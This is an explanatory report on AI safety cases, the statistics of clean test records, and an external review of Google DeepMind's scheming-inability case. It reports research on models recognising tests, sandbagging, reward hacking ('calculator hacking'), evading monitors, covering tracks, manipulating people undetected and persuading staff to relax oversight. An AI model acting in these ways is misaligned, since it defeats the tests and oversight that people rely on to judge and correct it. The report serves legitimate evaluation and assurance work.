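# Logical review of safety cases and empirical testing in deployment decisions: what each adds and how far reviewers differ

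## What a safety case is, and what testing and review each check

A safety case is an organised argument in which a developer or operator uses evidence to show why a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular setting. British nuclear operators, railways, offshore oil companies and the armed forces have written safety cases for decades. Since 2024, developers of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models, have taken up the idea. A safety case informs a deployment decision, the choice to release a system, restrict it or hold it back. Deployment includes release to a developer's own staff.

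A much-cited definition comes from a UK defence standard, Def Stan 00-56. According to ASEMS's *Safety Case and Safety Case Report* (2024), guidance for Ministry of Defence projects, the argument and its evidence must make a "compelling, comprehensible and valid" case that the system is safe for a given application in a given environment. The developer therefore has to address the environment as well as the system. For example, good results from a dosing program on an adult ward give little reason to trust it on a children's ward.

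*The Interpretation and Evaluation of Assurance Cases* (Rushby, 2015) divides an assurance case into three parts. The claim is the property that the developer asserts, the evidence is what people have observed or documented about the system, and the argument explains why that evidence is enough to establish the claim. A safety case is an assurance case in which the property is safety; in other assurance cases it might be security. The explicit argument is the new part. DO-178C, the guideline for software on commercial aircraft, lists 71 objectives for the most critical programs but does not state why meeting them makes the software fit to fly. In a safety case the developer has to supply that rationale, usually as a tree in which a top claim is supported by smaller claims and those are supported by evidence.

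Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024) add in *Safety cases for frontier AI* that a usable case must fix in advance its scope and the objective that counts as "safe enough". Their example objective for an AI model is a yearly probability below one in ten million of causing an event that kills a thousand or more people. In their account, the developer writes the case, an internal or external party reviews it, and a board of directors or a regulator decides. Sometimes a regulator both reviews and decides. Throughout, the working assumption is that the system is unsafe until someone argues convincingly otherwise.

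### Where safety cases came from

The British nuclear industry began using safety cases for reactor design after the Windscale fire of 1957, and legislation introduced in 1965 required them. Other industries followed, mostly after disasters of their own. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) traces the spread to offshore oil after the Piper Alpha explosion of 1988, and to the railways after the King's Cross fire of 1987 and the Clapham derailment a year later. The change reflected the view, set out in 1972 by a government committee under Lord Robens, that those who create a risk should control it and that the state should set goals instead of prescribing methods. According to Rushby, reportable accidents in the British offshore industry fell by more than 75% within a decade of the reform there. That is encouraging, but a before-and-after comparison cannot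 separate the effect of safety cases from that of other changes on the platforms after Piper Alpha.

Early safety cases were narratives. The demand for an explicit argument came in the late 1970s, when Britain was considering an American reactor design that relied on computers for critical functions such as emergency shutdown, and engineers found they had no good way to fit computers into the case. Even then, the argument was often hard to find in the prose. In 1995, three researchers who had studied industrial safety cases complained that they always had to annotate and cross-reference the text to find it. Diagram notations, which lay out claims and evidence as a tree, were developed in response to this problem.

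Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024) made an early detailed proposal for AI safety cases in *Safety Cases*. The UK's AI Security Institute made safety cases a research agenda the same year, and Anthropic and Google DeepMind have since included them in their safety frameworks. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), who are specialists in the older safety-case tradition, object that AI researchers mostly use the safety case to justify releasing a finished model, whereas in established practice the case begins with the design and follows the system until it goes out of service. They point out that engineers judge an aircraft safe because of decisions made throughout its development, with testing as one step among many.

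### Three questions about one argument

An invented example shows what there is to check. A hospital wants to deploy an AI assistant that drafts medication advice. Stripped to its bones, the safety case runs:

- The assistant gave no dangerous dose in 300 test questions.
- The questions represent real use.
- A pharmacist reads every draft.
- Therefore the assistant is safe enough to use in this hospital.

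The last line is the conclusion, or top claim, and the other three are premises. One can first ask whether the argument is valid, meaning that the conclusion must be true if the premises are. As it stands, the argument is invalid, because the assistant could be unsafe even if all three premises were true. The pharmacist might read a draft with a tenfold overdose, miss the error and let it through. The assistant might also recommend an ordinary dose of penicillin to a patient who is allergic to it, and a test that looked only at the size of doses would not catch this. The argument needs at least two more premises, that the pharmacist catches dangerous drafts and that wrong doses are the only serious way for the advice to go wrong. The second of these looks false.

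A sound argument needs true premises as well as valid logic. If no pharmacist is on duty on Sunday nights and drafts go straight to the ward, then the premise "a pharmacist reads every draft" is false, and fixing the logic will not help. Someone has to check the staff rota to find this out. *Logic and Epistemology in Safety Cases* (Rushby, 2013) similarly separates doubts about our reasoning from doubts about our knowledge of the system and the world around it. Its example is a computer-checked proof of the existence of God, where the logic is formally correct and most readers immediately question the premises.

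Reviewing the argument cannot reveal how the assistant behaves when someone runs it, such as whether it confuses micrograms with milligrams in one question out of two hundred.

Papers differ slightly on where they draw these lines. *Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation In Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby, 2024) treats each step of reasoning as a premise. Checking validity then means checking only that the claims fit together in form, and a badly justified step makes the case unsound rather than invalid. But the paper also separates premises we believe by thinking about the system from those we believe because of observations or measurements, which is close to how the work divides between review and testing.

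Strict validity is also a high standard. In a deductive step the premises guarantee the conclusion, whereas in an inductive step they only support it strongly. The move from 300 clean answers to a low rate of dangerous ones is inductive, however it is worded. Bloomfield and Rushby (2020), in *Assurance 2.0*, want every step to be deductive if possible and any remaining gap to be acknowledged openly. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) is more permissive, arguing that cases for AI need statistical and analogical reasoning alongside deduction. Either side could use the standard that Holloway and Wasson (2021), in *A Primer on Argument Assessment*, call cogency, which means that the argument gives rational grounds for believing its conclusion, to the level of confidence that the decision requires.

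### What a test reaches and what review reaches

The 300 questions test only one premise of the hospital's argument. More questions would strengthen the evidence for that premise by an amount that can be calculated statistically, but even ten thousand more error-free answers would not show whether the pharmacist notices errors. Review checks whether the conclusion follows from the premises and whether the developer relied on any unstated premises, neither of which the test covers.

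A simple test result can depend on many unstated claims. Bloomfield and Rushby work through a case of the kind used for some nuclear systems, where random tests support a claim about reliability. The evidence is that the system "passed N tests", but an unreliable system will also pass N tests eventually if failures along the way are ignored. The claim therefore has to become "N successive failure-free demands and no other failures". A challenger can then ask whether the means of judging each result was correct, whether the testers followed the procedure, and whether they tested the actual software. Each question adds a claim that needs its own evidence, as does the assumption that nothing else could have gone wrong.

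The hospital has to check the same things, and it cannot do so by running the assistant again. It needs to know whether these 300 questions were the only ones anyone put to the assistant or just the ones asked after the last round of fixes, who decided that a dose was not dangerous, and whether the version on the ward is the one it tested.

Once a reviewer has stated a missing premise, though, testing can often check it. The hospital could add drafts with known errors to the pharmacist's queue and count how many get through. This would test the assistant and the pharmacist together, and nobody would have thought to do it while they assumed that reading a draft meant catching its errors.

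A published review of a real AI safety case shows the same division. In 2025 Google DeepMind argued that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming, or covertly pursuing aims its developers did not intend. It claimed that severe harm would require both stealth at the level of the most skilled humans and situational awareness, a model's grasp of its own circumstances. Tests on proxy tasks, which stand in for the real abilities, indicated that the model fell short. In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, Barrett and colleagues (2026), a team of six, spent about four person-months reviewing the published case. Some of their strongest objections concerned the reasoning rather than the test scores. The case did not define "severe harm". Its claim that severe harm requires exceptional stealth rested on the premise that humans under ordinary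 oversight cannot cause such harm, which DeepMind had supported with little more than an analogy to its own employees.

The reviewers challenged that premise with two accidents, neither of which involved stealth. A faulty update from the security firm CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows machines in July 2024, and an erroneous software deployment in 2012 cost the trading firm Knight Capital more than $460 million after 45 minutes of runaway orders. Knight Capital's loss falls short of the billion-dollar threshold for severe harm that the reviewers had adopted, so their objection depends on the CrowdStrike case, with estimated losses of $2 billion or more in the UK alone. That case is enough to support the objection, which would hold even if the model had failed every stealth task.

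### Defeaters

Engineers use the term "defeater" for a specific reason to doubt part of a case. Rushby compares defeaters to hazards, since a defeater is a way for the argument, rather than the system, to go wrong. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of GPT-4 Turbo in Creating Defeaters for Assurance Cases* (2024) sorts defeaters into three kinds by what they target, and the hospital's case is open to all three.

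A rebutting defeater is a reason to think a claim is false. For example, if another hospital with the same assistant and the same pharmacist check reported an overdose that reached a patient, that would count directly against the conclusion, regardless of how good the argument for it is.

An undermining defeater is a reason to doubt the evidence. If the person who marked the 300 answers could not see the patients' kidney function, some doses marked as harmless may have been dangerous for patients whose kidneys clear the drug slowly. The assistant may still be safe, but the clean record no longer gives much reason to think so.

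An undercutting defeater challenges the inference from the premises to the conclusion, and the premises can all be true. The pharmacist does read every draft, but there are several hundred in a shift, and after weeks without an error the pharmacist has come to trust them and may miss a mistake. Barrett and colleagues make a similar objection to Google DeepMind's reliance on human oversight, citing automation bias (people's readiness to accept what a machine proposes), alert fatigue and more output than anyone could realistically review. Bloomfield and Rushby use the term more broadly, also applying it when the evidence is merely too weak to support its claim.

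Whoever maintains the case can investigate a defeater and show that it is mistaken. If it is correct, they can change the system or the argument, or, if the flaw is small enough, openly accept it as a residual risk. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) treats the case as incomplete and its top claim as unsupported until every defeater has been resolved in one of these ways. *Defeater Cards* (2026) offers a standard form for tracking defeaters, with fields for the claim being challenged, the people who raised the doubt and their expertise, and the risk that remains after mitigation.

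### Two open questions

None of this proves that review is worth the time it takes. The official inquiry into the loss of an RAF Nimrod aircraft over Afghanistan in 2006 highlighted how safety cases can become mere paperwork. Habli and colleagues favour the method but concede that industries have adopted it because it looks sensible, without conclusive evidence that it works. So it is fair to ask whether review adds rigour that tests lack, or whether a developer would do better to spend the same months on more testing.

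The other question is how much the result of a review depends on who does it. Some checks should give the same result whoever does them. Holloway and Wasson include checks of an argument's form, such as whether it has a single conclusion and whether each premise is a statement that could be true or false. Reviewers need judgement to decide whether a premise is believable or a step is strong enough. The six reviewers of the Google DeepMind case each read it alone at first, and those with more experience of AI, evaluations and safety assurance clearly spotted its problems more readily. A hospital or AI developer that commissions one review therefore hears only the doubts that its reviewers were equipped to raise.

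## What a clean test record can and cannot show

The hospital's assistant answered 300 test questions without giving a dangerous dose. Suppose it gives a dangerous answer with some fixed probability p each time. The chance that one answer is safe is then 1 − p, and the chance that n answers in a row are all safe is (1 − p)^n. A run of 300 safe answers would be practically impossible if p were one in ten, but unsurprising if p were one in ten thousand. The highest failure rate that is still plausible given the test record lies between those two values.

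By convention, a rate stops being plausible when it would produce such a clean record less than 5% of the time. Setting (1 − p)^n equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives a 95% upper limit on the failure rate:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, so for more than about 30 trials the limit is close to 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. For 300 clean answers, the limit is about 1%.

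If staff put 10,000 questions a day to the assistant, a 1% failure rate means about 100 dangerous answers a day. The true number could be much lower, even zero, but 300 clean answers cannot rule out 100. The hospital would need about 30,000 clean answers to lower the limit to one dangerous answer a day, and about 11 million to lower it to one a year. A single dangerous answer among the 300 would have raised the limit to about 1.6%, so a perfect score differs less from a near-perfect one than it seems to.

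Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, use a clean record to forecast reliability. Someone who knows nothing about a program's reliability, and then watches it run for t hours without failure, should give even odds that it will run for another t hours without failure, and a probability of t/(t + s) that it will do so for another s hours. If we count questions instead of hours, the chance that the assistant gets through its first day on the wards without a dangerous answer is 300/10,300, or about 3%. This looks harsh because it assumes complete ignorance at the start. Someone who knows how the developer built the assistant may reasonably begin with more confidence, but that confidence has to rest on evidence other than the 300 answers.

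### Failure rates too low to test

Under the rule of three, demonstrating a failure rate ten times lower takes ten times as many clean trials. Aviation engineers faced this problem early, because a common requirement for critical aircraft systems is less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini cite a calculation that even a fleet of 1,000 aircraft that met this requirement would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years, and each aircraft carries many critical systems.

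*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) calculates how long it would take to test software to this kind of standard. Its example is a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission, or one failure every ten billion hours on average. A single copy would take about 1.14 million years to fail. With 10,000 copies running in parallel, the wait would still be 114 years, and budgets rarely allow more than ten. The zero-failure formula requires about three times as many hours, all without a failure.

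Fixing bugs during testing does not solve the problem. Butler and Finelli took data from an experiment in which researchers removed bugs from a program one at a time. The failure rate per input was 98% after the first fix and below 0.1% after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would meet the aviation standard once 23 bugs were gone, but finding the last one would take about 340,000 years. Littlewood and Strigini explain that progress slows because the bugs that cause frequent failures show up first, so each fix removes a bug that causes failures less often than the one before. In one command and control system they studied, increasing the amount of testing nearly twelvefold increased the average time between failures less than fourfold.

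Systems that receive inputs rarely and run quickly are an exception. Butler and Finelli calculate that testing to the same standard would take about 1.3 years if a program gets one input a day in service and a tester can run each input in a tenth of a second. AI assistants share some of this advantage, since a developer can put questions to many copies at once. But someone also has to decide whether each answer is right, which often takes longer than producing it. If a pharmacist needs two minutes per answer, marking 30,000 answers takes 1,000 hours.

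The best-known application of the formula is to driverless cars. In 2013 there were 1.09 deaths on American roads for every 100 million miles driven. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock calculated how far driverless cars would have to travel without a fatality to show, with 95% confidence, that their rate was no higher. Their figure was 275 million miles, which is 3 divided by 1.09 per 100 million. Even without a death, a fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take twelve and a half years to cover that distance. To measure a fatality rate of this size to within 20%, the fleet would have to drive 8.8 billion miles, which would take 400 years and involve about 96 deaths. Reported injuries are much more common, at 77 per 100 million miles, so about four million injury-free miles would be enough to show an injury rate no higher than that of human drivers.

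Waymo reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to June 2026, almost exactly the distance that Kalra and Paddock calculated. It also reports 95% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than its benchmark for human drivers in the same areas. That is about 3 such crashes where human drivers would have had 58, which is strong evidence about serious crashes. The evidence on deaths alone is weaker. Even if none of those crashes had been fatal, the distance would be slightly too short to show that the cars kill no more people per mile than the 2013 average. According to Quartz (2026), analysts also caution that the cars drive only on pre-mapped urban roads. Waymo drove these miles as a taxi service, after it had decided to deploy. The company calls the crash data "retrospective validation" and uses a safety case to judge whether its cars are ready for the road.

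Some proposed targets for AI are even harder to verify by testing. Buhl and colleagues would limit the chance of a mass-casualty event to one in ten million per year, which would take about 30 million years without such an event to demonstrate.

### What the formula takes for granted

Besides the number of trials, the formula depends on assumptions about how the tester chose, ran and marked them. Running more trials of the same kind does not check those assumptions.

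The calculated limit holds only if the test questions are a random sample of the questions that staff will ask. Suppose a pharmacist wrote all 300 test questions and never thought of premature babies. Another 29,700 questions from the same pharmacist would lower the limit a hundredfold and still leave premature babies untested. Littlewood and Strigini add that a reliability figure from one setting does not carry over to another, and that nobody at the time knew how to convert it.

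AI developers often depart from random sampling on purpose. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, a 2026 OpenAI paper by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, describes the usual safety tests as a mix of handwritten, synthetic and deliberately difficult prompts. This is a sensible way to look for failures, but the resulting failure rate is a poor guide to how often the model fails in ordinary use. Many tests also consist of single questions rather than the conversations people have with models. Kumari's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* describes a November 2026 Anthropic paper warning that a model may refuse a harmful request at first and then comply after several follow-up questions.

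The trials also have to be independent. If the 300 questions are 30 situations, each reworded ten times, the assistant may well get all ten versions right or all ten wrong. The record then provides about as much evidence as 30 trials, not 300, and the upper limit rises to nearly 10%. The results look the same in either case, so someone has to read the questions to check whether they are independent.

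The limit also depends on how accurately the answers are marked. If the marker misses half of the dangerous answers, the limit doubles to about 2%, because the formula covers only the failures the marker notices. Adding questions does not expose the problem, because the marker records every missed failure as a success.

Finally, the record applies only to the version of the system that was tested. If the assistant had given a dangerous answer at question 200 and the developer had fixed the cause, the earlier 199 clean answers would count for much less. Littlewood and Strigini point out that a fix can introduce a new fault, and that there is no limit to the harm a bad fix can do. They thought only a long run without failure afterwards could give confidence in the fix. For an AI assistant, a new version of the underlying model raises the same doubt, and so may a change to its instructions or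 to the drug database it consults.

A developer's success with earlier products adds only a little confidence in the next one. Littlewood and Strigini put the chance that the next product will meet its target at (n + 1)/(n + 2) if all one knows is that the last n products did. After eight successes, that is 90%, far below the confidence a safety-critical system needs.

### Proxy tasks and hidden abilities

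Testers cannot let an AI model attempt the worst harms, such as attacking a working power grid, to find out whether it can cause them. They use proxy tasks instead, as Google DeepMind did for stealth and situational awareness. The safety claim then depends on how well success at the proxy predicts success at the real task, which the score does not measure.

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) had to choose between proxies for how likely a model was to give useful instructions for making dangerous substances. The probability of one specific harmful sentence took little compute to calculate, but a model can give the same help in other words. The probability of a telltale keyword within that sentence took equally little compute and had a similar weakness. Sampling many complete answers and checking them for the keyword came closer to measuring useful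 help, but took much more compute. They used the first two measures for most of their experiments. Even the sampling method only detects a word, and someone still has to argue that the word indicates useful help.

A low score may also mean that the testers failed to draw out an ability the model has. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) studied whether models can tell a test from real use. They gave OpenAI's GPT-5.4 transcripts from two standard tests, one of coding and one of professional work. When they asked for the likely motivation behind each exchange, GPT-5.4 almost never answered that it was to measure a model's performance. But it identified about 90% or more of the same transcripts as tests when they asked whether each exchange came from a benchmark or from real deployment. A tester who had used only the first question would have concluded that GPT-5.4 could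 hardly recognise these tests.

A model that succeeds at a task has the ability, but one that fails may still have it if the testers did not try hard enough to bring it out. Testers often have little time. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* reports that SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models' biology capabilities, got four business days with OpenAI's Astra model before its public release. According to a voluntary standard for evaluators, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. SecureBio reduced the scope of its assessment.

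### Models that recognise a test

An AI model, unlike a drug or a bridge, might behave differently because it is being tested. A model's recognition that it is in a test is called evaluation awareness. The model might recognize the hospital's questions as a test because they supply every patient detail and contain no spelling mistakes.

Li and colleagues measured how well 12 models could tell test transcripts from real ones, using 413 from tests and 333 from real use. Their score is the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen test transcript as more test-like than a randomly chosen real one, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect discrimination gives 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest. For Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, the newest model tested scored higher than the company's older ones. If that trend has continued, models released since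 then are even better at recognizing tests.

These scores come from asking models directly whether they are being tested, and a model that can recognize a test when asked may never think about it otherwise. Li and colleagues therefore treat the scores as an upper bound on what models notice unprompted. This bound holds only if the models answer honestly, which nobody has checked.

A model's recognition that it is being tested matters for safety only if it changes what the model does, and there is some evidence that it can. Li and colleagues cite several experiments in which altering the internal signals associated with recognising a test changed the model's safety-relevant behaviour. The direction of the change is hard to predict, because a model might behave well because it recognises a test, or badly because it has concluded that nothing in a simulation has real consequences. A tester therefore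 cannot correct for the effect by assuming that real behaviour is somewhat worse than the results suggest.

Sandbagging means deliberately underperforming on a test of ability. It is a particular problem when a developer releases a model because it failed a test of dangerous skills, since the bad score is then the main evidence of safety. If the model is sandbagging, more questions of the same kind would only produce more bad scores. Research published in 2025 showed that language models can underperform strategically, though that does not mean released models do so.

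Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the risk of losing control of AI, told NPR that there is now fairly strong evidence that current AI systems do not game their tasks in pursuit of long-term goals. Dan Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, has written that developers are losing the ability to evaluate models when the models believe nobody is watching. Both could be right, since Mallen was describing how current models behave and Selsam was worried about whether tests will continue to reveal this behavior.

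### Testing on real conversations

Running a system can reveal behaviour that nobody had thought of. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 developed a new form of reward hacking that the company calls calculator hacking. Reward hacking means finding a shortcut to a good score without doing the task as intended. Williams and colleagues found that their testing method, deployment simulation, would have exposed calculator hacking before release without anyone having to predict it.

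The method starts with real conversations between ChatGPT users and an earlier model, stripped of identifying information. The researchers cut each conversation off after a user's message and have the new model write the next reply. An automated audit looks for unfamiliar kinds of misbehaviour, and other AI graders count the familiar kinds. Because the conversations are a random sample of eligible ChatGPT use, the count is a forecast of how often each kind will occur after release. The sample leaves out business customers, coding products and conversations with attached files.

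This partly meets the formula's requirement for realistic trials, and it also reduces evaluation awareness. Models showed signs of suspecting a test about as often as in live use, and much less often than in traditional tests.

OpenAI also checked the forecasts by running the same graders on live traffic after release. In the 13 cases where the rate of a misbehaviour changed by a factor of 1.5 or more, the simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12, while tests built from prompts that had caused trouble before did so in 7. For GPT-5.4, though, the simulation was no more accurate overall than assuming that all 20 rates would stay the same as for the previous model. Its worst error was on calculator hacking, which it predicted in 1.7 of every 100,000 replies but which occurred in 35.2, about 21 times as often.

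The method is good at detecting large changes but much less reliable for estimating exact rates. But because the test is repeatable and its predictions are numbers, OpenAI knows the size of the method's errors and can work on reducing them. Outsiders can also repeat a version of the test. Forecasts based on WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, were weaker but still informative.

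### Prompts, tools and graders

Two competent teams can test the same model and get different results. The wording of a question can make an ability seem to appear or vanish, as the example of GPT-5.4 showed. Li and colleagues also compared a fixed set of five questions, which earlier researchers had chosen for one model, with sets tailored to each model. The fixed set lowered some scores by up to 0.08, which is more than the 0.05 difference between the oldest and newest OpenAI models in the study.

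The results also depended on which model had written the replies in the real conversations. This accounted for about 11% of the variation in how test-like the conversations seemed, and it could change the ranking of the models under study. All the models judged replies by Claude models to be more like real use than replies by GPT or Gemini models. Two studies could therefore report different levels of awareness if they took most of their real conversations from different companies' models.

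Tools make forecasts less accurate because a test environment rarely behaves exactly like the live one. For instance, a search may return different pages, or a file may no longer exist. Williams and colleagues traced most of their largest errors to such mismatches. They estimate that with a perfect copy of the live environment, their worst forecast for GPT-5.4 would have been wrong by a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. Using conversations from an older model added much less error.

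Graders also make errors. Developers increasingly use a second language model to mark the answers, since people cannot read them all. According to Kumari, Anthropic warns that AI graders can overlook harmful information, favour longer answers and prefer models from their own developer. A grader may also pass a harmful answer because it comes with a warning. In a separate Anthropic test, a model judging proposals for AI safety research agreed with experienced researchers 60% of the time. Judging research is harder than spotting an overdose, so the figure does not apply to the hospital, but it is a reason to check a grader against human experts before relying on a clean record it produces.

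The variation probably grows as systems become more complicated. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, told NPR that moving from a single model to a whole system, and then to several AI agents working together, adds many more sources of variance.

### Estimating rare behaviours

Even a large, realistic test will miss behaviour that occurs once in ten million replies, and a popular model may produce that many in a day. Several recent methods are designed to estimate the rate of such rare behaviour from far fewer trials.

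A model can answer the same question differently each time. It might refuse a dangerous request 999 times and comply once. Jones and colleagues therefore treat each question as having its own probability p of producing the bad behaviour, which is more informative than a single pass or fail. To compare questions, they convert each probability into a score, −log(−log p), which rises with p. They found that the highest scores lie close to a straight line when plotted against the logarithm of the number of questions. They fit a line to the ten highest scores in a small test and extend it to predict the score of the worst question in a much larger set.

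Misuse forecasts based on 900 questions predicted the highest risk among 90,000 questions to within a factor of ten 86% of the time. Across all the sample sizes tested, the share was 72%, and about a third of the forecasts were too low, which is the more dangerous error. The experiments used Claude 3 and 3.5 models, so the accuracy may differ for current ones. More fundamentally, the method assumes that the test questions come from the same distribution as the real ones, so it can't estimate the risk when users start asking different kinds of questions.

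*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) uses importance sampling, an established statistical technique, to estimate how likely a model is to give a harmful answer to a single question. The researchers alter the model's internal workings to make harmful answers more common, sample from the altered model, and then weight each answer according to how likely the original model was to give it. They can then estimate the risk from a handful of harmful answers, even when it would take impractically long to get one from the original model.

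Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) break a rare event into a series of more common ones in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*. A one-in-a-million event might consist of six steps that each have a one-in-ten chance. They start with random prompts, keep those that produce the most extreme responses, generate variations on them, and repeat until they reach the behaviour of interest. They then multiply the probabilities of the steps to get the probability of the rare event. They tested 12 models for runaway output, such as extremely long or repetitive answers, and in some cases needed only 200 trials.

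Runaway output wastes computing power and is easy to measure. To apply the same approach to dangerous advice, a grader would have to judge how close each answer came to being harmful. The prompts are also artificial strings of text generated by a mathematical procedure, and changing the procedure changes the probabilities. Eshra and colleagues therefore offer their figures for comparing models under identical conditions, and caution against reading them as rates in real use.

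## How the argument in a safety case is analysed, step by step

A clean test record supports a safety claim only through an argument, which reviewers can check step by step. In 2020, the engineer Robin Bloomfield and the computer scientist John Rushby proposed Assurance 2.0, a method for building arguments that withstand this check. *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) sets the standard at "indefeasible" confidence. People may still have doubts about the system, but they must have searched for them thoroughly and dealt with those they found, and they must have good reason to think that no doubt they missed would change the decision.

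The method allows only five kinds of step. A developer can make a vague claim precise, split a claim into parts, replace a claim about one thing with a claim about another (a design and the finished program, for example), calculate one value from others, or connect a claim to evidence. Because there are so few kinds, a reviewer knows what to ask about each.

Bloomfield and Rushby developed their method with aircraft and nuclear plants in mind, and engineers understand almost completely how those systems work. Nobody understands a large AI model that well, so the external review of Google DeepMind's safety case on scheming tests the method as well as the case.

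### DeepMind's argument

Mary Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind published the case in May 2025, in *Evaluating Frontier Models for Stealth and Situational Awareness*. A misaligned model is one whose aims differ from those its developer intended. In outline, they argued:

- A misaligned model could cause severe harm only if it had both stealth at the level of the most skilled humans and basic situational awareness.
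- Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these abilities.
- Therefore Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm, even if it were misaligned.

DeepMind supported the first premise with published research and its own analysis of threats. It supported the second with 16 tests, five of stealth and eleven of situational awareness.

According to *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, one stealth test required the model to do something subversive and then cover its tracks, and another required it to get prohibited content past an automated monitor. Gemini 2.5 Pro did poorly on both. The other three stealth tests concerned breaking rules over a long task, patterns of oversight, and steering a person towards a bad decision. In the last test, current models swayed people's decisions between 35% and 56% of the time without being detected. In nine of the eleven situational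 awareness tests, the model had to notice that it could not finish a task without changing a configuration file. The other two involved repairing a broken tool and finding information in logs. Gemini 2.5 Pro did not reliably succeed at these tasks either. DeepMind cautioned that it had few human scores for comparison and that some of its pass thresholds were "somewhat arbitrary".

### Fixing the claim, the system and the setting

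The first step is to restate the developer's top claim, using whatever documents describe the system, precisely enough that people could agree on what would make it false.

A developer has some choice about how strong a claim to make. It can assert that a model poses no risk of cyberattack, or only that the chance of an attack costing more than a stated sum is below a stated percentage. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* points out that the weaker, numerical claim may deserve more confidence. The paper compares the difference between a claim and confidence in it to the difference between a forecast of "sunny tomorrow" and the forecaster's record of being right.

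DeepMind's claim was strong and loosely worded. The paper's abstract described the models as "almost certainly incapable" of severe harm through scheming, but the diagram of the argument omitted both "almost certainly" and scheming. Taken literally, it also covers harm from honest mistakes. The reviewers understood that DeepMind chose this wording deliberately, because it expected human oversight to prevent severe harm whatever the model's aims.

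The case did not define "severe harm". In another 2025 paper, DeepMind researchers had described it as harm "consequential enough to significantly harm humanity" and left the exact threshold to society. The reviewers therefore drew a threshold from a New York law on AI safety and a British government risk scale. They counted an incident as severe if it caused more than $1 billion in losses, more than 100 deaths or thousands of casualties.

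It was also unclear which system the claim covered. DeepMind had mainly tested the model by itself, whereas an employee would use it with stored memory, software tools and access to company files. The reviewers drew up their own description of such a system, with 11 components, including the language model, the monitors, the access controls, the person who assigns the work and the person who approves it. The other components matter because they can make up for what the model lacks. For example, the instructions might state where the model is running, even if it would never work that out on its own.

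DeepMind wrote of "internal deployment" without saying whether this meant its own laboratory or all of Google, which has about 185,000 employees and runs Android, Chrome and Search. The same model could do far more damage if deployed across Google. DeepMind expected the case to hold for the model's immediate successors within four months, but gave no measurable sign that would show when it had expired. This gap matters because developers are working to improve some of the abilities that the case depends on a model lacking. An agent is more useful if it understands its circumstances, and a chatbot is better if it grasps what other people believe, which is also an ability that deception requires.

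### Checking each inference

Once the claim is fixed, reviewers check whether the smaller claims at each step of the argument guarantee the larger one. In Assurance 2.0, each step can include a side-claim, an extra premise needed for that guarantee to hold. If a developer argues that a system is safe because hazards A, B and C have been dealt with, the side-claim is that there are no other hazards and that these three do not combine into something worse. The hospital relied on an unwritten side-claim of this sort when it tested only for wrong doses.

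The analysis produces a list of defeaters, each attached to the claim or step it challenges. An unanswered defeater leaves a claim unsupported, but Bloomfield and Rushby do not count the claim as false. If the hospital has no pharmacist on Sunday nights, its argument fails, but the assistant might still be safe for some other reason. Similarly, an unanswered defeater in DeepMind's case would not show that Gemini 2.5 Pro was dangerous.

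Two reviewers each analysed one branch of DeepMind's argument and then criticised each other's work. They listed 20 defeaters. DeepMind had already acknowledged half of them in its paper, including that a model might act too fast for human overseers and that its tests might be too narrow.

DeepMind's argument is logically valid. If severe harm requires both stealth and situational awareness, and the model lacks one of them, the model cannot cause severe harm. The reviewers objected to the premise that severe harm requires both. A model with stealth but no situational awareness might find everything it needed to know in its instructions, and one with situational awareness but no stealth might persuade employees to relax their oversight, or work openly with people who wanted the harm.

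If those objections are right, either ability might be enough, and DeepMind would have to show that the model lacks both. The reviewers recommended this change, which would make the argument harder to sustain. At present, the conclusion holds even if the stealth tests are misleading, as long as the situational awareness tests are sound. After the change, a mistake in either set of tests would undermine it.

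The reviewers also found that DeepMind had attached evidence directly to claims, with no argument explaining why the evidence supported them. Feakins and colleagues found the same flaw in a template for AI cyber safety cases, where evidence alone supports the claim that a system "poses no risk" of a new kind of cyberattack. A missing explanation is easy to overlook in a diagram because the box for the claim still has evidence underneath it.

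### Looking for counter-examples

Some premises are general rules, which a single real exception can refute. DeepMind's first premise depended on the rule that humans under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm. The reviewers cited the CrowdStrike and Knight Capital accidents as exceptions, though only the CrowdStrike accident was large enough to count as severe.

Someone defending DeepMind could reply that CrowdStrike's engineers made a mistake, whereas the safety case is about a model that causes harm on purpose. This reply works only if DeepMind narrows its top claim to harm through scheming, as the reviewers also recommend. Even then, the example has some force, because if a bad update can get through ordinary checks by accident, a saboteur who could pass off a bad update as routine might not need much stealth.

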